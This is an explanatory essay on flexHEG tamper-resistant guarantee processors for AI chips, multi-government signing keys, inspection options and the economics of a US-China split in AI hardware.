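Beijing distrusts chips that only Nvidia can update, and Washington would be just as wary of chips that only Huawei can update. Some researchers have proposed a chip whose rules no single government can change. If rival governments could trust it, built-in checks would no longer push each bloc to accept only its own hardware.

The fullest proposal is flexHEG, set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA.

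### A second processor in a sealed box

The design adds two parts to an AI chip. The first is a guarantee processor, a general-purpose processor that handles all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. It can therefore count the chip's operations, encrypt whatever leaves and sign statements about the work, whereas ordinary attestation covers only a chip's identity and firmware.

The second part is an enclosure around both processors and the chip's memory. If someone cuts into it, a detection circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs the statements. Designers could also make the circuit blow tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip. The circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely and use the enclosure as a kill switch.

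Anyone could read the guarantee processor's plans and code, which could build on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two existing open designs for security hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the mildest version, in which the processor only issues signed certificates and the chip's owner decides whether to show them to anyone. A stronger version also enforces rules, for example by halting a training run that passes an agreed size. The power to change those rules could belong to the owner alone, to one government or to a group of states.

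### Two keys for one set of rules

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model unless both consent. Each has a data centre with 50,000 flexHEG chips as fast as Nvidia's H200. At peak speed, such a data centre would reach the limit in about 23 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 2 million seconds

The scheme could work like this:

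1. Each government creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one at home. The factory writes both public keys into the permanent memory of every guarantee processor.
2. Experts from both countries read the code for the rule, and each government signs the same version.
3. Every guarantee processor checks the signatures. It installs the rule only if both are valid.
4. While the chips train a model, their guarantee processors count the operations and combine the counts over encrypted links. At 10²⁶ they halt the run, unless both governments have signed an exception.
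5. The Chinese data centre sends Washington a signed statement that the run stayed under the limit, and the American one sends Beijing the same.

Washington learns that the declared Chinese chips ran the agreed code and kept to the limit. It doesn't learn what the model does, what data went into it or how close the run came to the limit. A run of 10²⁵ operations produces the same statement as one of 9 × 10²⁵. Neither government alone can raise the limit, exempt its own chips or add a location check. Stealing one government's key wouldn't be enough to make these changes either, whereas an ordinary operating licence relies on a single issuer's key.

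Requiring both governments to sign updates could give each of them a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors stop a chip unless it regularly installs a signed update, perhaps every three months, so that security fixes reach every machine. Either government could then block a change by refusing to sign, but if it kept refusing, every flexHEG chip in both countries, including its own, would stop within three months.

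Adding more key-holders only partly solves this. If any *k* of *n* states can approve an update, any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. With five states and four required signatures, blocking takes two, so no state can cause a shutdown alone. But four states can outvote the fifth, and China is unlikely to accept rules that the United States and three allies could pass without it. A rival that insists on a veto has to give the other side one too, and either could then cause a shutdown. The states could instead let the old rules stay in force when an update fails. The chips would keep running, but known security holes would stay open.

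If China withdrew, it would get little use from its 50,000 chips, which would either stop working or keep enforcing the limit. Opening the enclosures would wipe the keys and perhaps destroy the chips. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state with its own factories could still leave gradually by making chips without the guarantees. The United States could do this more easily than China, because its companies buy most of the world's advanced chips while Huawei cannot meet demand at home.

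Whether leaving would pay depends on how soon the other side noticed. Petrie and colleagues built a simple game-theory model in which an agreement holds under three conditions: a cheat would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed, uncoordinated development would carry at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and neither government would value victory at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation shows why these numbers matter. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, then cheating is worth

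0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

which is almost exactly break-even. If early detection cut the chance of winning to 50%, cheating would be worth only 0.68. A government that valued victory at twice the existing balance would cheat even at 75%, since the result would be 1.35.

### What each side would have to inspect

Petrie and colleagues envisage experts from each side reviewing every decision in the design documents and code, and investigating any the designers cannot justify. Because an open design is useful only if the factory follows it, the plants that make the guarantee processors and enclosures would keep this work separate from other production and admit observers.

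The guarantee processor could be a separate chip or a section of a larger one, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A separate chip looks easier to agree on because both governments could watch one modest production line, whereas monitoring a section of Nvidia's main die would require Chinese observers inside TSMC's most advanced factories.

Inspectors would also pick finished parts at random and take them apart, destroying them, to compare the circuits with the plans. For a 95% chance of picking at least one altered part, they would need to sample roughly 3 divided by the share of parts that were altered. If one part in a hundred were altered, they would have to destroy about 300.

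Sampling works best against the threat that worries buyers most, a rival government shutting down their chips. That government would have to alter most of the chips, and if it altered even half, a sample of five would include an altered one 97% of the time. Hiding a secret training run takes fewer altered parts, perhaps 10,000 in a million, so detecting them requires the sample of 300. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise an altered part, which is more plausible for a small open processor than for a whole GPU.

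Millions of chips already in use have neither a guarantee processor nor an enclosure. Owners could put locks, seals, sensors and cameras around existing servers, and reprogram a server's network card to act as the guarantee processor. These measures would resist tampering by a smuggler better than tampering by a government. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one flexHEG variant in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

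Undeclared chips are harder to deal with, because neither the seals nor the signatures apply to them. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because one large training run could be split across several sites with about 5,000 chips each. Few plants make AI chips, and inspectors could recognise them by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.

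Factory monitoring cannot account for chips that have already left the factory. By one estimate, smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024 alone. If those chips were as fast as H200s, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in just over eight days at peak speed. Washington would need a credible count of smuggled chips before it could rely on signed statements produced by declared chips, and Beijing would have to admit that the smuggled chips were in China.

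### Inspection without on-chip functions

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace advanced technology. International inspectors could start almost immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. This puts nothing inside the chip, so it avoids China's complaint about remote shutdowns.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing, so a data centre would also keep a log of its jobs. Inspectors would re-run a sample of the jobs on machines that both sides trust, then check whether the unexplained time could hide a forbidden run. A forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours on H200s at peak speed. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm that 20 million went to permitted work, the remaining 16 million are too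 few for the forbidden run, but two such months would leave 32 million, which is enough. Scher and Thiergart call machines that both sides trust "a tall order", because a rival could tamper with those too.

They find it more promising to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. A link of one megabyte a second could carry around 250,000 word fragments a second, which is enough to answer users' questions in text. But chips training a model together must constantly exchange large sets of adjustments. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, one full exchange at two bytes per parameter is 3.2 terabytes, which would take 37 days over the same link. Even if engineers compressed the adjustments a thousandfold, each exchange would take 53 minutes, and training needs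 thousands of them.

Inspectors can be fooled, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly showed, and they see more than governments want to reveal. Petrie and colleagues worry that inspections could expose national secrets and pass technology to a rival, so they want the chips to do the checking. They accept that simpler methods might be enough if the states trusted each other a little more. But each government has recently been turning away some of the other's inspectors, even for ordinary electronics.

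| Method | What it requires | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with cameras | Access to data centres | Possible immediately (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Access, and minor changes to existing technology | Probably feasible (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Guarantee processors added to existing chips | A new design, and access to install it | Under two years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart) |
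| Enclosures that resist a hostile state, with software for complex checks | Research, new chips and watched factories | Possibly several years (Petrie and colleagues) |

The estimate of under two years starts from when someone funds the work. In his 2026 ratings, Ansari was less hopeful about checks that must withstand a cheating owner.

### An agency for chips

Some organisation would have to employ the inspectors and keep the register of chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would first test advanced models, then monitor whether states follow agreed safeguards, and later try out audits of data centres. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let only states that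 comply import the best chips. It would start with a unique number for each chip and a registry, then add random audits, and only then build functions into the chips.

The supply chain suits such a treaty because few companies control it. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the civilian goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the treaty's main reward, access to imported chips, would mean less to China, which already refuses many of them and is building its own. Belfield would also build the agreement on existing export controls, so unless China helped to write it, it would probably enlarge the American sphere instead of joining the two.

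### Hidden functions, joint monopoly and delay

Even a perfect guarantee processor would sit next to an AI chip whose design Nvidia or Huawei keeps secret. The processor would limit what a hidden function in the chip could do, because every message to or from the chip passes through it. But it could not recognise a trigger disguised as ordinary data, or stop a function that runs on a timer. Petrie and colleagues would add physical inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage, so that a cheat would have to evade several methods at once. This combination is a good safeguard for a treaty limiting AI training, where a little undetected cheating may be tolerable, but a much weaker one for a military buyer, for whom one successful shutdown could be a disaster.

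Another objection is that shared keys could give two governments joint control over everyone else's computing. If the United States and China made all the advanced chips and held both keys, they could agree to cap training in Brazil or Indonesia. A country that feared a shutdown order would then have no rival supplier to turn to. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

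Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a "significant potential for abuse", but argue that rules needing several major states' approval would be hard to use for one state's political ends, and that chips that only verify, without enforcing anything, would give governments no new power to coerce. Requiring several approvals protects against one government acting alone, but two governments that agree could still use the rules against a third country. Verification-only chips answer the objection better, although they would not physically stop a cheat. Third countries could also demand keys of their own, which would slow agreement.

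Delay may be the hardest objection to answer. A government that expects to win has little reason to pause for several years while engineers finish a sealed chip, and one that is behind has little reason to accept limits that preserve its rival's lead. Petrie and colleagues recommend starting the research anyway, because better chip security also protects models from theft and, they argue, even a few prototypes would let rival states test each other's models without seeing the weights.

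### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI but have barely discussed verification. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, in what China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg also reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council that week for systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments.

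Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Trump and Xi's Washington summit of 23 to 25 September. The one item on AI sets up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The list does not mention chips, although looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests. Before the summit, Trump had written of the technology, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

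Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices in November for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026)). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of what they would be or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

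Bessent gave the most specific account, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

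A flexHEG chip would help little with that promise. It can count the operations in a training run, but it cannot detect whether an officer approved a strike. Petrie and colleagues think chips in military drones might one day verify how the drones are set up, but they see no easy way to stop an army from swapping the chips when war begins.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). A joint test on a few dozen prototype chips would need far less agreement and would fit the discussion of model testing that Bessent wanted.

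## Whether a split is the likely outcome

A split between American and Chinese AI hardware will last only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that no major power would gain by changing course alone. Washington and Beijing might both prefer a single market and still be stuck with two, because whichever moved first would take a risk and get nothing in return.

More than one arrangement can be an equilibrium. A single market would also last if China trusted Nvidia's chips enough to buy them and Washington gained more from the sales than from controlling the chips. The outcome depends on what buyers and sellers stand to lose and on the order of events.

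### The buyer's choice

Take a government deciding whether its country should run on foreign AI chips. Let V be what the foreign chips are worth over their working life, after paying for them, and U what the best home-made chips are worth. Let p be the chance that the seller's government uses its access against the buyer in that time, and L the loss if it does. The buyer keeps foreign chips while

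V − pL > U

It therefore leaves once p passes (V − U) ÷ L.

Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100, U is 60 and L is 500. L is several times V because a shutdown would also stop the banks, factories and hospitals that depend on the chips. The buyer leaves once p passes (100 − 60) ÷ 500 = 8%. If home-made chips improve until U is 85, it leaves once p passes 3%.

The seller will find it hard to win back a buyer who has left. The table follows one buyer through a dispute with the seller's government.

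| Stage | p | Foreign chips (V − pL) | Home-made chips (U) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the quarrel | 5% | 75 | 60 | Keep foreign chips |
| During the quarrel | 10% | 50 | 60 | Leave |
| Afterwards, with better home-made chips | 5% | 75 | 85 | Stay away |

The buyer does not return even when the risk falls back to its starting level, because while it was away it built factories, trained engineers and moved its software. The seller's government could win the buyer back by pushing p below 3%, but a government that has just threatened a buyer will struggle to look safer than it did before. The seller could also offer a better chip. If V rose to 120, the buyer would return as long as p was below 7%. Washington's export controls rule that out for China, because they keep Nvidia's best chips off the Chinese market.

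The formula also helps to explain why Chinese companies want Nvidia chips that Beijing would rather they didn't buy. A company counts only its own losses from a shutdown, while a government counts everyone's. Suppose p is 15% and L is 100 for the company and 500 for the government. The foreign chips are then worth 85 to the company and 25 to the government. If domestic chips are worth 60 to both, the company will want to buy the foreign chips and the government will object.

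U also varies with the task. If U is 60 for training, where Chinese chips are weak, and 85 for inference, where they do better, then at a p of 5% the best choice is Nvidia for training and Huawei for inference. Beijing asked its technology companies to do roughly this in the summer of 2026.

A country can also use both foreign and home-made chips, and often should. Losing a quarter of its chips would do much less than a quarter of the damage of losing them all, since it could move the vital work to the rest. Suppose the loss from a shutdown is L times the square of the foreign share. At a p of 8%, a buyer using only foreign chips or only home-made ones gets 60. A buyer with half of each gets 80 from the chips and expects to lose 0.08 × 500 × ¼ = 10, which leaves 70. A government that thinks this way would ration foreign chips instead of banning them, much as Beijing has done with the H200.

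### The seller's choice

For Washington, building access into exported chips pays if the security it adds is worth more than the sales it loses. Let d be the share of sales lost because of the access. Let G be the gain on each chip still sold, mainly from less smuggling, and C the cost of each lost sale, including the profit, the influence and the boost to a rival chipmaker. Access pays while

(1 − d) × G > d × C

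With illustrative values of 4 for G and 10 for C, access benefits Washington as long as it loses less than about 29% of its sales as a result. A location check would probably drive away fewer buyers than a kill switch, because it threatens them less.

C is easy to underestimate because part of the cost comes years later. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, models what American chipmakers would lose if they could sell less to China, or nothing at all. ITIF argues that lower revenue would reduce research and so weaken later generations of chips. In the buyer's formula, V would then fall for every customer, including those who kept buying American chips. But ITIF models blocked sales, and checks alone should cost the industry less.

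The comparison changes if Washington would otherwise ban the chip sales. The United States would lose those sales anyway, so each chip sold under checks is a gain, provided the sale is worth more than the remaining risk. Supporters of the Chip Security Act make this argument about Malaysia.

China, by contrast, already turns away most of the chips that Washington approves, so American chipmakers would lose few further sales there if Washington added access. While the access exists, Beijing has one more reason to keep refusing. Neither side gains much by changing course first, so a split would sustain itself once it started. Only buyers in third countries could still make Washington reconsider, and most of them have no domestically made chips to turn to.

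### Coercion and fragmentation

The buyer's formula takes p as given. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, explain why buyers might expect pressure whenever they depend heavily on one country. Their basic model concerns financial services such as international payments. It has one powerful country, the hegemon, whose system works better the more people use it. Each other country has a home alternative, which also improves with use but serves only its own firms. Events happen in a fixed order:

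1. Each government taxes, subsidises or restricts what its own firms use. It cannot change these policies later.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign firm an offer: do something costly, such as making a payment or dropping another supplier, or lose access to the hegemon's system.
3. Each firm accepts or refuses, and then produces.

A firm accepts the hegemon's demands as long as it is no worse off than it would be without the hegemon's system, so the hegemon can take the whole difference. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a firm earns 100 with the global system and 40 with the home alternative, which is poor because hardly anyone uses it. The hegemon demands 60, and the firm keeps 40. A government that foresees this does better to ban the global system at the start. All its firms then use the home alternative, which improves until they each earn 60 instead of 40.

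Every other government has the same reason to leave. The hegemon ends up with nobody to threaten, and each country earns 60 where its firms could have earned 100. In the basic model, each country's best policy is a complete ban, although every country would be better off if nobody used coercion or needed to defend against it. Countries that act separately to reduce their dependence therefore fragment trade more than is good for all of them. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop", because each departure makes the shared system less useful to the countries that remain. They regard total fragmentation as an extreme case, and in their general model governments move away from the hegemon but need not leave altogether.

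The hegemon can do better by limiting its own power. If it could bind itself to take no more than 20, the firms would keep 80, their governments would let them stay, and the hegemon would get 20 instead of nothing. But it must make a promise it cannot break, and the paper gives international bodies such as the World Trade Organization as examples of how to do this. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches doesn't meet that standard, because Congress can change it. Chips that need several governments' signatures would come closer to meeting it.

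The same paper also contains a good argument against a complete split. If the hegemon cuts off its supplies, the price of a country's imports of that product rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − ω))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

where ω is the hegemon's share of those imports and σ measures how easily buyers can swap one supplier's product for another's. Take σ as 2, a round number that makes the exponent 1. A hegemon with 95% of the supply can then raise the price twentyfold, and one with 85% less than sevenfold. Moving a tenth of a country's purchases to someone else removes about two thirds of the threat. American firms' share of the world's AI computing power is near the top of that range. A country could therefore gain much of the security it wants from a modest number of other chips, if it could get them.

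Several of the paper's assumptions fit AI chips well. Nvidia's CUDA software is valuable largely because so many people use it, and Huawei's software improves as DeepSeek and others fix it. Firms in the model ignore the national effects of their purchases, as ByteDance does when it asks for more H200s. The model also assumes that firms can switch suppliers after a cut-off but cannot quickly create a new industry, and an advanced chip industry takes many years to build. Finally, the model's hegemon presses its customers to neglect their alternatives, as Washington did when it warned companies worldwide that using certain Ascend chips could break American law.

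The model would fit AI chips better if they had government access built in. The threat in the model is an immediate loss of the hegemon's product, and a kill switch, unlike an export ban, could cause that.

Other assumptions in the model fit the chip trade badly. It has a single hegemon, whereas China could answer a chip cut-off by withholding refined minerals, which should make Washington more cautious and so lower p. The basic model also treats all countries as alike, each with a home alternative, but Malaysia has none. With U at zero in the buyer's formula, it would keep American chips until p passed 20%. If it then left, it would have to buy from Huawei and depend on China instead. Finally, the hegemon in the basic model takes everything it can, while Washington has mostly asked for compliance with its export rules. The 25% of H200 proceeds that Trump reserved for the US government comes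 closest to the payments in the model. Clayton and colleagues provide no estimate for chips. They use 2019 trade data and find that American power rests on finance and Chinese power on manufacturing.

### Forces for and against

Distrust, export bans and state purchasing all push buyers towards a split. Distrust raises p, and recent diplomacy has done little to lower it. In *The chip war's next battleground*, the historian Chris Miller notes that the November summit in Shenzhen did not extend the two countries' trade truce beyond January, and he expects AI supply chains to become the main battleground.

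Export bans lower V because they leave China to choose between older American chips and its own. State purchasing raises U by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers while their products are still inferior. Beijing can do this on a large scale because the state pays for so many data centres.

Washington also uses its purchasing power, though so far mainly against Chinese models. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The Chinese state-owned newspaper notes that Microsoft already offered one of DeepSeek's models to its own customers. A government can remove a rival's products from its own purchasing in a few weeks, but doing so does not split the commercial market.

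The largest force against a split is the performance gap. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, an investor's blog post by Heffernan, cites Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It also cites a CNAS estimate that only 26% of the advanced chips SMIC makes for China are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC. The Chinese company CXMT can use only a fifth of the output from its newest high-bandwidth memory line, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) estimate that China is 5 to 10 years away from making its own EUV machines or chip-design software.

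Scale also matters. Suppose, again for illustration, that a generation of chips and its software costs $10 billion to develop. A maker that sells five million chips has to recover $2,000 on each. One that sells 750,000, about what Huawei plans to make of its latest chip this year, has to recover more than $13,000. Leaving CUDA is also hard because engineers who know it must spend time learning and repairing other software.

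Smuggling and rented computing also help keep the market from splitting. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that computing rented abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. By that estimate, more than 40% of the computing power available to Chinese developers depends on routes that Washington is trying to close. These routes keep Chinese engineers working in CUDA and make improving Huawei's alternative less urgent.

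The November rule on rentals and the proposed location checks both aim at these routes, so better enforcement by Washington would weaken one of the main ties holding the market together. There are early signs of this. According to Hindustan Times, Alibaba will probably train its Qwen models increasingly on chips from its own subsidiary, and Tencent's president has warned that training will slow. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are in more danger, because they lose money and must keep releasing new models to attract investors. They may find middlemen to rent chips for them in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, at least for a while.

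A split would also require the American side to cut its own ties to China. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* reports International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. Natalucci and Rebucci argue that this limits how far the United States can force China out of the chip supply chain.

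The two sets of forces work at different speeds. A government can ban a chip in a day, but closing the performance gap or building refineries takes years. In the short run, the split therefore slows China's progress in AI. That gives Beijing a reason to relax its own restrictions for a time, but an even stronger reason never to depend on Nvidia again. Most of the forces holding the market together are likely to weaken with time, and the November rule has made them weaken sooner.

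### What a split would cost

In *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021) simulated trade barriers high enough to stop nearly all trade in high-tech goods between rival blocs. They estimated the combined losses from reduced trade, from workers and capital moving to less productive uses, and from fewer ideas crossing borders. These losses reached about 5% of GDP for many economies. To estimate the effect of ideas crossing borders, they used data on patents and research spending, and found that foreign research had added 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the leading countries between 2000 and 2013.

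Third countries lose most when they have to choose a side. The table gives the long-run change in output from the second kind of damage alone, when the United States and China stop trading high-tech goods with each other.

| Country | Others trade with both | Others trade only with their larger partner |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.6% | −1.4% |
| United States | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| Germany | 0.0% | −3.3% |
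| South Korea | +0.1% | −2.0% |
| Malaysia | +0.4% | −1.5% |

Malaysia gains slightly if it can sell to both sides and loses if it cannot. If the two rivals force other countries to choose a side, the rivals lose less than several of those countries do, which may explain why Washington is less worried about the idea than Malaysia is.

These figures are a poor guide to a split in AI chips. The simulation's high-tech goods include phones, machinery and cars, so the 5% covers far more trade than chips alone. The simulation also leaves out foreign investment and any effort by governments to replace what they lose, and it predates the current AI boom. Cerdeiro and colleagues also warn that the two sides might develop incompatible standards, which would make a split harder to reverse.

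Later estimates range widely. VoxEU's *The economic costs of fragmentation* estimates that broken trade links would cost between 0.2% and 7% of world output, depending mostly on how severe the break is and how easily economies adjust. If technology decouples as well, some countries could lose 8% to 12% of their output.

The effects so far look much milder. In *Playing with Blocs*, Bonadio, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured changes in trade costs between 2015 and 2023. Trade between the American and Chinese blocs became more expensive, but trade within each bloc became cheaper, and they calculate that real income in the median country rose by 0.4% to 0.6% as a result. This is a useful check on the gloomier forecasts, but it covers all kinds of trade, and most of the period came before the first American limits on AI chips. They also find that the median country would have been slightly better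 off in the other bloc, so governments evidently did not choose sides for the sake of trade.

For AI, the larger cost may be the growth a country misses. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Global Impact of AI* that AI will add between 1.3% and nearly 4% to world output over a decade. If poorer countries have limited access to AI, the American gain is more than three times theirs. If AI raises output by more than estimated, a shortage of chips would cost those countries more.

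Countries that keep links to both sides could escape some of this. *AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) finds that fragmentation slows the spread of AI, but that these "connectors" can attract diverted trade and end up better off than they would be without fragmentation. Kazakhstan and Singapore are trying to do this, but it works only while Washington and Beijing tolerate it.

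None of these estimates makes a split unlikely. A government that fears a wartime shutdown will accept losing 1% or 2% of output to protect itself against one, and in the buyer's formula a large enough L outweighs almost any gain from trade.

### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | Chips | Models | Who could gain by changing course alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant system | American almost everywhere | Mostly American | China, by building its own chips |
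| Several national systems | Each country's own | Each country's own | The European Union, by importing better chips |
| Two closed spheres | American or Chinese | American or Chinese | China, by offering its models abroad |
| Divided hardware, shared models | American or Chinese | Both, in most countries | Perhaps China, by importing some American chips |

**One dominant system.** Clayton and colleagues make the best economic argument for a single system. They argue that everyone gains when more people use a shared system, so an ideal planner would subsidise it. American officials once tried to create a single system for strategic reasons. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) says the AI Diffusion Rule aimed to lock other countries into American infrastructure and standards before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. Under the rule, most countries could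 have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice as many if they adopted American controls. Foreign cloud companies seeking a more generous licence would have had to submit plans for limiting Chinese equipment.

Goujon and colleagues doubted that the plan would work, and Washington never enforced it. American chips dominate outside China even without it. Inside China, American dominance is not an equilibrium, because Beijing expects to be safer with its own chips and has already begun to move away from American ones.

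In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues, every country ends up relying on its own alternative. Almost no country can do this for AI chips. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes the usual view that only the United States, and to a lesser extent China, can control the whole of its AI technology. The paper calls this the "N-2 problem", since every other country depends on one or both, and proposes that countries coordinate how they specialise.

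Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that diversity improves security, because a system is harder to corrupt or bring down if no single power controls every layer. It also argues that American policy changes too often for allies to rely on it. Both proposals involve groups of countries sharing the work, which is more realistic than 30 national chip industries. A country that insisted on its own chips now would have worse AI than its neighbours and would gain by importing again. National data centres and models that run on foreign chips are more plausible.

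Rhodium Group comes closest to arguing for two closed spheres. Its researchers point out that China has both a protected home market and enormous production capacity, which no Western country can match alone. They want the United States and its allies to pool their demand and agree on standards for trusted networks that would keep out Chinese connected technology. They see China's dependence on foreign markets as its weak point, because without them much of its manufacturing capacity would stand idle.

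This is more a plan than a forecast, and it depends on a loose coalition. In November 2026, ten members of Pax Silica signed a new declaration on AI supply chains. Within days, according to The Standard, the leaders of two signatories, Australia and Singapore, met Chinese leaders and kept their AI contacts with Beijing open. Rhodium Group reports that businesses even in the United States are moving routine work to cheap open-weight models. If the spheres closed, businesses would lose those models, and Beijing would lose one of its best means of winning influence abroad.

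In Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, argues that AI hardware is dividing while models remain shared. She compares AI with the internet, where China and others added controls on top but kept the common base because a network is worth more the further it reaches. No such network effect protects AI chips from a split, but downloadable models still cross borders. She adds that if China mastered advanced lithography, the hardware would divide further. That would raise U in the buyer's formula.

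Of the four outcomes, this one best passes the equilibrium test. Washington would gain little by relaxing its controls alone, as it found when it approved the H200 and Beijing kept most of the chips out. Beijing would gain little by closing off its models, because it gives up nothing by sharing them and they make other countries less dependent on American ones. Either could try to stop third countries from using the other's models, but enforcement would be expensive and unpopular.

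China's own chips fall furthest short in training, so Beijing could gain by letting in some of the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. A limited number would add little to its dependence on Washington. The hardware would then split unevenly, with Chinese chips taking over inference and state-funded work first, and Nvidia's staying in Chinese training clusters until Huawei could make enough good replacements.
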